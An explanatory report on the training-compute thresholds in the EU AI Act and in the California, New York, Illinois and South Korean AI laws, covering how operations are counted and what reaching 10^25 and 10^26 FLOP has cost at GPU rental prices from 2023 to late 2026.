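# What It Costs to Reach the Training-Compute Thresholds in AI Law, and What Happens When Compute Gets Cheap

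## What are the compute thresholds in AI law, and why do they count operations?

A compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations set by law. A developer that uses more than this number to train an AI model has extra duties, such as testing the model for dangerous capabilities or reporting accidents to a public authority. The threshold is 10^25 operations in the European Union's AI Act and 10^26, ten times as many, in the laws of California, New York, Illinois and South Korea.

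Lawmakers set the thresholds to cover the developers of a few very large models and leave most others alone. Because the thresholds are fixed numbers of operations, the cost of reaching them changes with the price of an operation, even if no legislature votes to change the law.

### Operations, chips and orders of magnitude

To train a model, a computer runs large amounts of text or other data through it and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. This takes arithmetic, mostly additions and multiplications of numbers with a fractional part. Each such addition or multiplication is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A model's training compute is the total number of operations used to train it.

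FLOP measure an amount of work, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, uses Nvidia's A100, an AI chip, as an example. The A100 is rated at 312 trillion FLOP per second, so it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that speed. At the same speed, 10^25 FLOP would take about 1,000 of these chips a year, and 10^26 would take about 10,000. Real training runs need more chips or more time because they reach only part of a chip's rated speed.

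Cloud companies rent out chips by the GPU-hour, which is one hour's use of one graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that does most AI training. An A100 GPU at its rated speed performs about 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP takes roughly 9 million GPU-hours and 10^26 FLOP takes roughly 89 million.

A threshold of 10^26 operations is ten times as high as one of 10^25. According to Heim and Koessler, training compute for notable models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that pace, it grows tenfold in about 20 months.

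The frontier means the largest or most capable models at a given date, so it changes over time. The US state laws instead define a "frontier model" as any foundation model (a general-purpose model with broad training data) trained with more than 10^26 operations, even if newer models have far surpassed it.

### The thresholds that are law in December 2026

| Law | Training compute | Status in December 2026 |
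|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 | In force, with enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10^26, plus other criteria | In force since 22 January 2026; no fines for at least a year |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act | 10^26 | Most provisions take effect on 1 January 2027 |
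| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US AI Diffusion Framework | 10^26 | Rescinded in May 2025 |

The European threshold creates a presumption that a provider can rebut. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, consolidated to July 2026, a general-purpose model belongs to the class "with systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", and a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have them. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 allow a provider to contest the classification with evidence about what the model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also place a model in the class by its own decision, whatever its training compute, so a model below the threshold can still face the full set of duties.

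Those duties are the heaviest of any law in the table. The provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) reports that since August 2026 the Commission can also evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

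California's SB 53 makes its threshold part of a definition, so there is no presumption for a developer to rebut. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Anyone who trains one must publish a transparency report when releasing it, including its intended uses and any restrictions on them. The developer must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days about any critical safety incident, such as an injury or death caused by loss of control of a model. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an authority within 24 hours.

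Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks they find in their internal use of frontier models. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control.

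New York's law is now almost the same as California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version on 27 March 2026. According to the law firm Cooley's comparison, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the rewrite nearly copies California's definition of a frontier model and drops a test based on the dollar cost of compute. Some differences remain. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It also bars large developers from operating a frontier model in the state until they have filed a disclosure statement and paid a share of the regulator's costs. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, compared with a cap of $1 million per violation in California.

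Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The enacted law again sets the threshold at 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026; Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). It adds a new requirement that large developers hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. The first version of New York's law required such an audit, but this was later dropped. According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Illinois law takes effect in two stages, with most provisions in the first. A version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* from before final passage sets 1 January 2028 as the start date for the risk frameworks and audits.

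These are the three states in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an October review of enacted frontier-AI laws. Congress could still override the state laws, as the White House urged in March 2026, but Cooley points out that they stand until Congress or a court acts.

Of the five thresholds, South Korea's depends most on other conditions. Under its AI Basic Act, a model must reach 10^26 operations and also meet all the other conditions. The International Trade Administration, a US government agency, lists these as state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights. Developers of such models must identify, assess and reduce risks, and have a system for managing them. Yoo (2026) reports that the government will hold off on investigations and fines for at least the first year.

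The Korean ministry's threshold is a cumulative total of 10^26 operations, as Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) correctly states. Even specialists sometimes confuse this total with a speed. ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* gives it as 10^26 operations per second, which would require about 320 billion A100 chips running at once.

The US federal thresholds of 10^26 operations no longer have legal force. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required companies to notify the government of training runs above that number, including planned ones. They also had to report how they protected the model's weights (its trained parameters) and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. That same month, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Framework, an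 export-control rule that used 10^26 in its controls on model weights. The department rescinded it in May 2025. California's threshold matches the one in the Executive Order, as Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* notes.

### Which operations count

Developers usually train a model in several phases. The first, pre-training, is long and uses most of the data. Shorter phases follow, including fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards or penalizes the model's outputs. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training compute. Fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. Other companies also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so counting fine-tuning would require measuring every version and would bring many more firms under the rule.

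The three state laws count the compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other "material modifications" as well as the original training run. Recital 111 of the EU Act, part of its explanatory preamble, also mentions the generation of synthetic data, which is training material that a computer produces. Cooley warns that later training could push a model over 10^26 operations even if its pre-training stayed below, and advises companies that retrain other firms' frontier models to check whether the New York law applies to them.

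### Why compute and not something closer to risk

Legislators are concerned about what a model might do, which a count of operations measures only indirectly. Heim and Koessler give the fullest defence of using the count anyway. They published it after the Executive Order and the AI Act had set their thresholds, so it justifies a choice governments had already made and cannot show the drafters' reasons.

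Much of the case for compute thresholds is that a developer can estimate training compute before a run begins, from the model's design and the amount of data. Developers already have reason to estimate it carefully, because a large run ties up tens of thousands of chips and the budget depends on the estimate. By contrast, no one can test a model's capabilities before it exists or count its users before its release. A compute threshold therefore allows legal duties to start early enough to affect how a company trains the model and guards it during training. SB 53's definition of "frontier developer", for example, includes a person who has started a training run and intends to take it past 10^26 operations.

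Outsiders can also check the figure. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer used and for how long, so it can confirm the total without seeing the model's design or training data. The calculation takes little work and yields a single number, whereas scores on capability tests have many dimensions and go out of date. California's SB 53 instructs the officials who review its definitions to prefer ones that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that a developer can apply before training starts.

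The link between compute and danger is weaker, and Heim and Koessler explain it in steps. More training compute lowers a model's loss, the measure of its errors in prediction, along regular curves called scaling laws. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk, because people can misuse the model for worse purposes and will rely on it in more important settings. Each of these relationships is only approximate. Some abilities appear to jump while loss falls smoothly, and the harm a capability does depends on who wants to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. The researcher Sara Hooker, to whom they respond in their paper, doubted in 2024 that it was a good enough proxy and expected fixed thresholds to become obsolete quickly.

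Heim and Koessler reply partly that compute is hard to game. A developer who uses the same methods with less compute gets a weaker model, so staying below the threshold also reduces the danger. By contrast, a developer could lower a model's score on a particular benchmark without losing much capability. The argument for compute assumes that methods stay the same. Algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for a given capability, so later developers can build an equally capable model below the threshold. Heim and Koessler accept this and expect the change to be gradual.

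Their main answer, though, is to use compute only as an initial filter. Because compute is a crude measure, crossing a threshold should trigger light and reversible duties, and more burdensome duties should depend on better evidence. Compute would identify the models that deserve a closer look, and evaluations of those models would determine which safeguards their developers need. Regulators in other fields already work this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and only then studies the site in detail. The EU's Digital Services Act uses a threshold of 45 million monthly users to identify the platforms that must assess their systemic risks.

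By that standard, the present laws do fairly well. California and New York mostly require disclosure, and the EU lets a provider argue for an exemption. Illinois requires more of a company based on the operation count because it mandates an audit, although the audit checks whether the developer has followed the act and does not prescribe particular safeguards.

The remaining argument for counting operations is that training costs rise in proportion to them, so a threshold in FLOP is also, at any given moment, a threshold in dollars. Heim and Koessler estimated that the compute for a training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and about $70 million at 10^26. They assumed that Nvidia's H100, a newer chip than the A100, rents for $1.80 an hour, and called that assumption optimistic. Only well-resourced organisations could spend that much on one run, so startups and university groups would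 stay out of scope without a regulator having to examine each one. Heim and Koessler also cautioned that cheaper compute would bring smaller developers over a fixed threshold.

California's lawmakers also expected the price of compute to keep small developers below the threshold. SB 53's opening findings include the aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". A statement in the California Legislature's analysis of the bill describes companies that train with 10^26 FLOP as spending hundreds of millions of dollars, several times Heim and Koessler's estimate for a single run. The bill's definition of a frontier model contains a number of operations but no price.

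## How is a number of operations turned into a sum of money?

To price a threshold, a developer divides its number of operations by the number one chip performs in an hour, then multiplies the result by the hourly rent for a chip. A chip's actual speed depends heavily on how the developer trains the model, so one reasonable estimate for a threshold can be several times another, even at the same rent. The developer also needs to know how many operations a planned run will take and which of them count under the law.

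### Estimating the operations in a run

*Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), describes two ways a developer can estimate training compute. One uses the model and its data, and the other uses the chips and how long they ran.

To estimate from the model and its data, the developer needs the number of parameters and the number of tokens, the words and pieces of words in the training data. For each token, the computer first runs the model forward to make a prediction. This takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The research group Epoch AI follows the same convention in *Estimation*, the notes to its database of models, because chip makers also rate their products that way. The computer then works backward through the model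 to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter. That makes six in total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The European Commission (2025) gives the same formula in an annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. In one of its examples, training a language model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the EU threshold. A model with 100 billion parameters would reach 10^25 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens.

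The formula leaves out some of the computation in attention, the part of a model that relates each token to the others in a text. The omitted computation grows with the length of the text, but the error is usually small. For Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, Erben and colleagues compare the simple estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP with a detailed one of 4.06 × 10^25. The gap is only about 6%, even though about 5% of the training used long texts of 131,000 tokens. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the developer counts only those active parameters.

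The hardware estimate needs no information about the model's design:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × rated speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's rated speed that a real training run achieves. Erben and colleagues put it at 20% to 60% for language models. It is below 100% because chips lose time while data moves through their memory and because some calculations cannot start until others have finished. In another of the Commission's examples, a developer used 370,000 GPU-hours on H100 chips. With a rated speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second and an assumed utilisation of 50%, this gives about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

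Specialists disagree about which estimate to prefer. Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the model and data when it has enough information, because hardware estimates typically rest on assumptions. Erben and colleagues mainly recommend the hardware method for regulators, since it is simple, works for any training technique and lets a developer keep the model's design secret. In their draft guidance, though, they suggest calculating both and taking the harmonic mean, an average that leans towards the lower figure. For 23 models with enough public information to try both methods, the results differed by a factor of about 1.4. That difference is small enough for most purposes, but it could affect whether a model near a threshold falls under the law.

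The Commission lets providers choose any method, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30% and document their assumptions.

### Which operations to include

The state laws count the compute used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as in the original run, but the definitions in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act give no method for estimating the total and no margin of error.

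Compute from every training phase is added together, so a developer that uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and 1.5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning passes 10^26, although neither phase would alone. Later phases are becoming more important as developers train models to reason. Erben and colleagues note that reinforcement learning for reasoning took a significant portion of total compute at the Chinese company DeepSeek.

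The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* are more detailed. They are not legally binding, but the Commission says they will guide its enforcement. As a general rule, providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, in particular any that directly updates its parameters. They should also count the compute used to generate synthetic data, unless the data is publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the operations used to generate all 100 count.

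Under the Commission's guidelines, providers can leave out:

- evaluations and red-teaming, which test a model without improving it;
- exploratory research and failed experiments that help only through what the staff learn from them;
- the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs a developer uses to train a smaller one, a technique called distillation;
- the training of auxiliary models, such as reward models, which score outputs during reinforcement learning;
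- calculations that the computer repeats to save memory.

Erben and colleagues would also exclude the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data. A developer can train many models on such data, and an auditor would struggle to tell which model produced it. Erben and colleagues also see no reason to treat a company that generates its own data differently from one that buys it. But they acknowledge that recital 111 of the AI Act supports counting this compute, and the Commission followed the recital.

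Developers still pay for the work on the Commission's list, so a company can spend much more on compute than reaching a threshold costs while its official count stays below that threshold.

### From operations to dollars

The crossing cost is the dollar cost of the compute for one training run that just reaches a threshold. It excludes staff and earlier experiments. The formula is:

crossing cost = threshold ÷ (rated speed × utilisation × 3,600) × rent per GPU-hour

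The rated speed is in FLOP per second, and the factor of 3,600 converts it to FLOP per hour.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, worked through this calculation in March 2024 in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*. He assumed that a developer rents H100s and trains in FP8, a number format that uses 8 bits for each value. His steps were:

1. **Find the rated speed.** Nvidia's data sheet gives 3,958 trillion FLOP per second for FP8. That figure assumes sparsity, a feature that doubles the speed by skipping values set to zero. Developers generally cannot use it in training, so Clark halved the number and rounded it to 2,000 trillion.
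2. **Allow for utilisation.** At 40%, the chip performs 800 trillion FLOP per second, or 2.88 × 10^18 in an hour.
3. **Divide the threshold by the hourly figure.** It takes 3.47 million GPU-hours to reach 10^25 FLOP and 34.7 million to reach 10^26.
4. **Multiply by the rent.** At $2 an hour, 10^25 FLOP costs $6.9 million and 10^26 costs $69 million.

Taking the speed straight from the data sheet is an easy mistake to make in the first step, and it gives half the correct cost.

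The $2 rent is based on a bulk discount, and rents have since changed. Clark's 40% is for a developer that has worked hard on efficiency. He supports it with the 46% Google reported for PaLM, a 2022 large language model.

Training runs also go wrong, so Clark multiplied his results by 1.5 to cover bugs, problems with the cluster and "general screwups". This raised his estimates to about $10 million for 10^25 FLOP and $104 million for 10^26. The factor is a rule of thumb, and chip failures alone would not justify it. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that chip failures about every three hours during the training of Llama 3 reduced utilisation by only around 1%. Most of the extra 50% would have to cover mistakes that force a developer to discard work and start again.

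Clark also priced 10^26 FLOP on the older A100, at a rent of $0.80 an hour. The A100 does not support FP8, so he used BF16, a 16-bit format in which its rated speed is 312 trillion FLOP per second. He assumed 60% utilisation, based on anecdotes. The run would take about 148 million GPU-hours and cost $119 million before any allowance for failures. The A100 is the more expensive way to reach the threshold because an hour on it costs 60% less than an hour on the H100 but does less than a quarter as much work.

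Clark predicted from these sums that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it had expected. By early 2024, probably very few companies had spent $100 million on a single training run, but many had spent more than $10 million.

At the same prices, the Commission's 30% margin of error on 10^25 FLOP equals about $2 million of compute. A 30% error on 10^26 FLOP would equal about $21 million.

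### How much the assumptions matter

The table applies the formula to an H100 at $2 an hour, with no allowance for failures. It uses rated speeds of 2,000 trillion FLOP per second for FP8 and 1,000 trillion for BF16. The row for FP8 at 40% is Clark's calculation.

| Format | Utilisation | GPU-hours for 10^25 FLOP | Cost of 10^25 FLOP | Cost of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 | 60% | 2.3 million | $4.6 million | $46 million |
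| FP8 | 40% | 3.5 million | $6.9 million | $69 million |
| FP8 | 20% | 6.9 million | $13.9 million | $139 million |
| BF16 | 40% | 6.9 million | $13.9 million | $139 million |
| BF16 | 20% | 13.9 million | $27.8 million | $278 million |

Training in BF16 instead of FP8 doubles the cost, and halving utilisation from 40% to 20% doubles it again. The cost varies sixfold across the table, although every row uses the same chip at the same rent. A skilled team can therefore reach a threshold for much less money than a team new to large training runs.

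A utilisation figure means little without the rated speed it refers to. An H100 running at 40% of its rated FP8 speed is running at 80% of its rated BF16 speed, which is more than real BF16 runs achieve. Switching to FP8 speeds up the arithmetic, but the movement of data may not keep up, leaving the chips waiting more of the time. If a team reaches 40% utilisation in BF16 and its training runs 1.5 times as fast in FP8, its utilisation falls to 30% of the higher rated speed. Performing 10^25 FLOP then costs $9.3 million, compared with $13.9 million in BF16 and Clark's figure of $6.9 million.

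### Why lower precision makes a threshold cheaper

Numerical precision is the number of bits a computer uses for each value. With fewer bits, a chip moves less data and can do more calculations at once. Erben and colleagues give the usual rule that halving the bits doubles the operations per second on the same hardware.

The thresholds do not adjust for precision. The European Commission's guidelines instruct providers to count all operations equally, whatever their precision. California's definition, as AGORA reproduces it, does not mention precision. An operation on two 8-bit numbers therefore counts as much as one on two 16-bit numbers, although it takes about half the chip time. If a developer moves from BF16 to FP8, the cost of crossing a threshold can fall by up to half on the same chips at the same rental price.

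Erben and colleagues support counting operations equally regardless of precision. They report that a model trained with 32-bit numbers performs only slightly better than one trained with the same number of operations on 16-bit numbers. An operation count is therefore about as good a guide to capability at low precision as at high precision, though it is a worse guide to how much money the developer had.

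Chip makers are now moving to 4-bit formats. Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports that on its newer chips FP8 is twice as fast as BF16, while FP4 is four times as fast on the GB200 and six times as fast on the GB300. If the chips ran at full speed and their rent stayed the same, a threshold that cost $14 million to reach in BF16 would cost $3.5 million in FP4 on a GB200.

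Training runs do not get the full benefit, because some of a model's layers need more precision than 4-bit numbers provide. Nvidia recommends keeping about 15% of the network in a higher precision, mostly near the end, and found that training broke down when every linear layer (the layers that do most of the multiplication) used FP4. If 15% of the operations stay at BF16 speed and the rest run four times as fast, the whole run is about 2.8 times as fast, which would cut the $14 million in the example to about $5 million on a GB200. If the rest run six times as fast, the whole run is about 3.4 times as fast. The real saving would be smaller, since Nvidia also kept attention and several other parts of the model in higher precision.

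Models trained in FP4 are nearly as good as those trained in FP8. Nvidia trained a model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens in FP4 and compared it with the same model trained in FP8. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the FP4 model scored 62.58% and the FP8 model 62.62%. The FP4 model was somewhat worse at coding, and its loss was slightly more than 1.5% higher towards the end of training.

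Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) later narrowed the gap in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*. They combined the best features of earlier methods to train an 8-billion-parameter model and a 30-billion-parameter mixture of experts on a trillion tokens each. With the last 15% of the network in BF16, the final loss exceeded that of full BF16 training by less than 1.2% for the smaller model and less than 0.81% for the larger. When they used FP4 for every layer of the smaller model, training became unstable after 300 billion tokens.

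None of these runs came near a legal threshold. Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter run used about 7 × 10^23 FLOP by the formula for parameters and tokens, a fourteenth of the EU's 10^25, and the runs by Agrusa and colleagues were smaller. Problems with FP4 can appear late in training, so results from small runs may not hold for larger ones. Agrusa and colleagues found that the ranking of the methods did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and that weaker methods often looked better at first. FP4 could plausibly cut the cost of crossing the threshold to less than half of its BF16 level, but these experiments do not establish that it works for a run of 10^25 FLOP.

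At even lower precision, it would be less clear how to count operations. Erben and colleagues discuss networks with one-bit values, which replace most multiplications with simple additions. They suggest that the factor of six in the formula could fall as low as 0.16 for these networks, which would let a developer train on nearly 38 times as many tokens before reaching a threshold. But they derive the 0.16 from the energy the operations use rather than the number of operations, which seems inconsistent with their advice to count every operation equally.

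### Renting chips and owning them

Clark's calculation is for a developer that rents chips. A developer that owns its chips can use the same formula but replaces the rent with its own cost per hour. This is mainly depreciation, which is the purchase price spread over the chip's working life, plus electricity and upkeep.

Suppose a company buys its GPUs instead of renting them. It pays $40,000 per GPU, including a share of the servers and network, and keeps each one busy 80% of the time for four years. That gives about 28,000 working hours, so depreciation is $1.43 an hour. If each GPU and its cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts, and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, power adds 11 cents an hour. At $1.54 an hour, the 3.47 million GPU-hours needed for 10^25 FLOP cost $5.3 million, compared with $6.9 million at Clark's rent. The company would also have to pay for buildings, maintenance staff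 and interest, which would offset some or all of the savings.

The chip's working life affects the cost far more than the price of power does. If better chips make the current ones obsolete after two years, the hourly cost rises to $2.97 and the cost of crossing the threshold rises to $10.3 million. Doubling the electricity price would add only about $0.4 million.

Buying GPUs also takes much more money upfront than renting them. Large training runs usually last two to four months, according to Erben and colleagues. To fit the EU threshold's 3.47 million GPU-hours into 90 days, a company needs about 1,600 GPUs, which would cost $64 million to buy in this example. A company that rents can reach the threshold without raising that sum. For 10^26 FLOP, a company needs about 16,000 GPUs, which would cost $640 million to buy. The owner can use the GPUs for other work afterwards, so only a small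 part of the purchase price counts as a cost of that run.

The purchase price can also understate what a training run costs a developer that owns its GPUs. If other companies would pay $3 an hour to rent those GPUs, the developer gives up $3 of income for every hour it trains on them, however little it paid for them. Market rent is therefore the better measure for comparing the cost of crossing a threshold at different times, even for developers that own their chips.

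## What have 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP cost since 2023?

In the first half of 2023, a developer renting Nvidia H100s on a one-year contract would have paid roughly $9 million to $12 million for 10^25 FLOP. By October 2025, the cost had fallen to $5 million to $7 million. A year later, it was back up to about $9.5 million at the prices customers were paying, or $12 million at the prices cloud companies advertised. For 10^26 FLOP, each figure is ten times as high if the developer pays the same rent per chip for a large cluster as for a small one.

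### One method, several kinds of price

The H100 figures in this section use Clark's assumptions (FP8 at 2,000 trillion FLOP per second, 40% utilisation and no allowance for failures), so 10^25 FLOP always takes 3.47 million GPU-hours and the cost changes only with the rental price. Each extra dollar of rent per GPU-hour adds about $3.5 million to the cost of reaching the EU threshold and $35 million to that of reaching the US state thresholds.

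Assuming a constant 40% utilisation leaves out differences between providers. The semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis found that one type of H100 server at Google Cloud had 10% lower utilisation than average when training models of about 70 billion parameters, and 15% to 20% lower with mixture-of-experts models. A developer using those servers would need more GPU-hours for the same number of operations.

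The bigger difficulty is choosing which rental price to use. A list price is the rate a cloud company advertises. A transaction index averages what customers paid in completed rentals. A contract price is the rate a provider and customer negotiate for a fixed term and seldom publish. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, contracts account for most of the market by value, and providers often change list prices only after contract prices change. A series that switches from one kind of price to another can jump even if no customer's rate changed.

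### From 2023 to April 2026

SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* includes prices for one-year H100 contracts since early 2023. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers and reports the 25th to 75th percentile range of prices. The table uses those prices to calculate the cost of crossing each compute threshold.

| Date | One-year H100 contract, per GPU-hour | Cost of 10^25 FLOP | Cost of 10^26 FLOP |
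|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 | $9.4–11.8 million | $94–118 million |
| Second half of 2023 | $2.65–3.30 | $9.2–11.5 million | $92–115 million |
| January–March 2024 | $2.50–3.10 | $8.7–10.8 million | $87–108 million |
| April–June 2024 | $2.20–2.50 | $7.6–8.7 million | $76–87 million |
| October–December 2024 | $1.90–2.10 | $6.6–7.3 million | $66–73 million |
| April–June 2025 | $1.80–2.10 | $6.3–7.3 million | $63–73 million |
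| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $5.0–6.8 million | $50–68 million |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | $5.2–7.1 million | $52–71 million |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | $6.9–9.4 million | $69–94 million |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | $7.3–9.4 million | $73–94 million |

Clark's figure of $6.9 million for 10^25 FLOP is a low starting point for comparisons with later years. It uses a discounted price of $2 an hour from March 2024, when a developer on a typical one-year contract would have paid $8.7 million to $10.8 million for the same compute.

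Many developers were still training on the older A100 in 2023. Clark assumed it rented for $0.80 an hour. At that price, with utilisation kept at 40% instead of Clark's 60%, 10^25 FLOP in BF16 takes 22.3 million A100-hours and costs $17.8 million.

The H100 was cheaper mainly because it supports FP8, so moving to it saved money only for developers who also switched to that number format. With BF16 and 40% utilisation on either chip, reaching the threshold would have cost slightly more on H100s than on A100s. The H100 cost would have been $19.4 million at $2.80 an hour, the middle of the range in early 2024.

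From early 2023 to October 2025, the middle of the price range for one-year H100 contracts fell by 44%, from $3.05 to $1.70. Providers had plenty of chips and competed to keep them rented before the next generation arrived. Most people in the industry expected rents to keep falling as Nvidia delivered more of its newer Blackwell chips, which include the B200 and B300.

List prices started much higher than contract prices. SemiAnalysis also publishes a composite index, which combines the survey with prices from cloud companies and marketplaces and gives the largest clouds more weight. The index was $6.62 in the second half of 2023, when typical one-year contracts cost about $3. At that price, 10^25 FLOP cost $23 million. A startup paying close to list price could therefore have spent more than twice as much to reach the threshold as a company with a contract.

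The composite index then didn't show the start of the rise. It slipped from $2.84 to $2.80 between October 2025 and March 2026, while the middle of the contract range rose almost 40%, from $1.70 to $2.35. By February, providers had sold out of on-demand H100s, which customers rent by the hour without a commitment. When SemiAnalysis tried to find just 64 H100s or H200s (a version of the H100 with more memory), half the providers it asked had none left.

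In early 2026, a developer looking for the 1,600 H100s that a 90-day run to 10^25 FLOP requires would probably have had to sign a contract. A one-year contract for that many chips, at $2.35 per chip-hour, costs about $33 million. The prices in SemiAnalysis' survey assume that the customer pays 25% in advance, which in this case is about $8.3 million, or roughly the cost of the 90-day run. The developer can use the chips for other work during the remaining nine months, and SemiAnalysis heard of customers who sublet part of their clusters, but the developer still has to commit far more money than the run costs.

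### The rise during 2026

Later H100 figures come mostly from transaction indexes, so they do not exactly continue the contract series. Ornn, a trading platform for computing power, publishes an index based on completed rentals. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports that Ornn's H100 price rose from $2.69 in early August to $3.28 on 7 September, which raised the cost of 10^25 FLOP from $9.3 million to $11.4 million. The price was volatile and had been in the mid-$2 range at some point in that period.

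In mid-October, another transaction index, which covers neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips), stood at $2.74 an hour. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares that index with a provisional median advertised rate of $3.53, from 36 listings by 34 providers, but cautions that the two measures use different data and periods. At these rents, 10^25 FLOP costs $9.5 million or $12.3 million, and 10^26 FLOP costs $95 million or $123 million. Transaction indexes can also differ from each other. The neocloud index was about $2.62 in mid-September, days after Ornn's reached $3.28.

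Both October figures are well above Clark's $6.9 million. But $9.5 million is not unusual compared with typical one-year contracts from the same quarter as Clark's estimate. The rise in 2026 reversed most of the earlier fall in the cost of reaching the thresholds on an H100, but did not clearly push that cost above its 2023 level.

Rents for newer chips rose much faster. Tunguz reported in the spring that Ornn's price for the B200 was $2.31 in early March and $4.95 in late April. Tunguz's *How Large is the AI Circle?* puts it at $8.77 on 20 October. The H200 cost about $2.03 in early March, $0.28 less than the B200. FutureSearch's *January 2027* (2026) puts it between $3.47 and $3.78 by mid-June. On 23 November the B200 cost $9.07 and the H200 $6.53, so since March the B200's rent had almost quadrupled and the H200's had more than tripled.

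Silicon Data, another price tracker, shows a much smaller rise. 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* uses its data to report that B200 spot rents, the prices for immediate use, were 28% higher in November than in May. Rents rose 22% on 12-month contracts and 14% on 24-month contracts. Ornn's B200 price rose by more than 80% from late April to late November. Some of that gap may come from the choice of dates, since Ornn's prices swing widely. Dune notes that the B200 fell 13% between 20 July and 17 August. Both trackers show that rents rose, but a developer with a long contract probably saw a much smaller increase than Ornn's figures suggest.

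### Are newer chips cheaper per operation?

Nvidia rates the B200 at about 4,500 trillion FLOP per second in FP8 without sparsity, 2.25 times the speed used here for the H100. At the same utilisation, 10^25 FLOP takes 1.54 million hours on a B200. The B200 is the cheaper way to reach a threshold if its rent is less than 2.25 times the H100's.

Compute was much cheaper in March 2026. According to Dune, contracts on Kalshi, a prediction market, implied that an H100 rented for about $1.70 an hour that month. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP cost $5.9 million. On a B200, at Ornn's figure of $2.31 an hour, it cost $3.6 million. By the autumn, the B200 was no longer cheaper.

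| Date in 2026 | H100 rent | B200 rent | 10^25 FLOP on H100s | 10^25 FLOP on B200s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 September | $3.28 | $6.75 | $11.4 million | $10.4 million |
| 16 October (H100), 20 October (B200) | $2.74 | $8.77 | $9.5 million | $13.5 million |
| 28 November | $2.95 | $9.52 | $10.2 million | $14.7 million |

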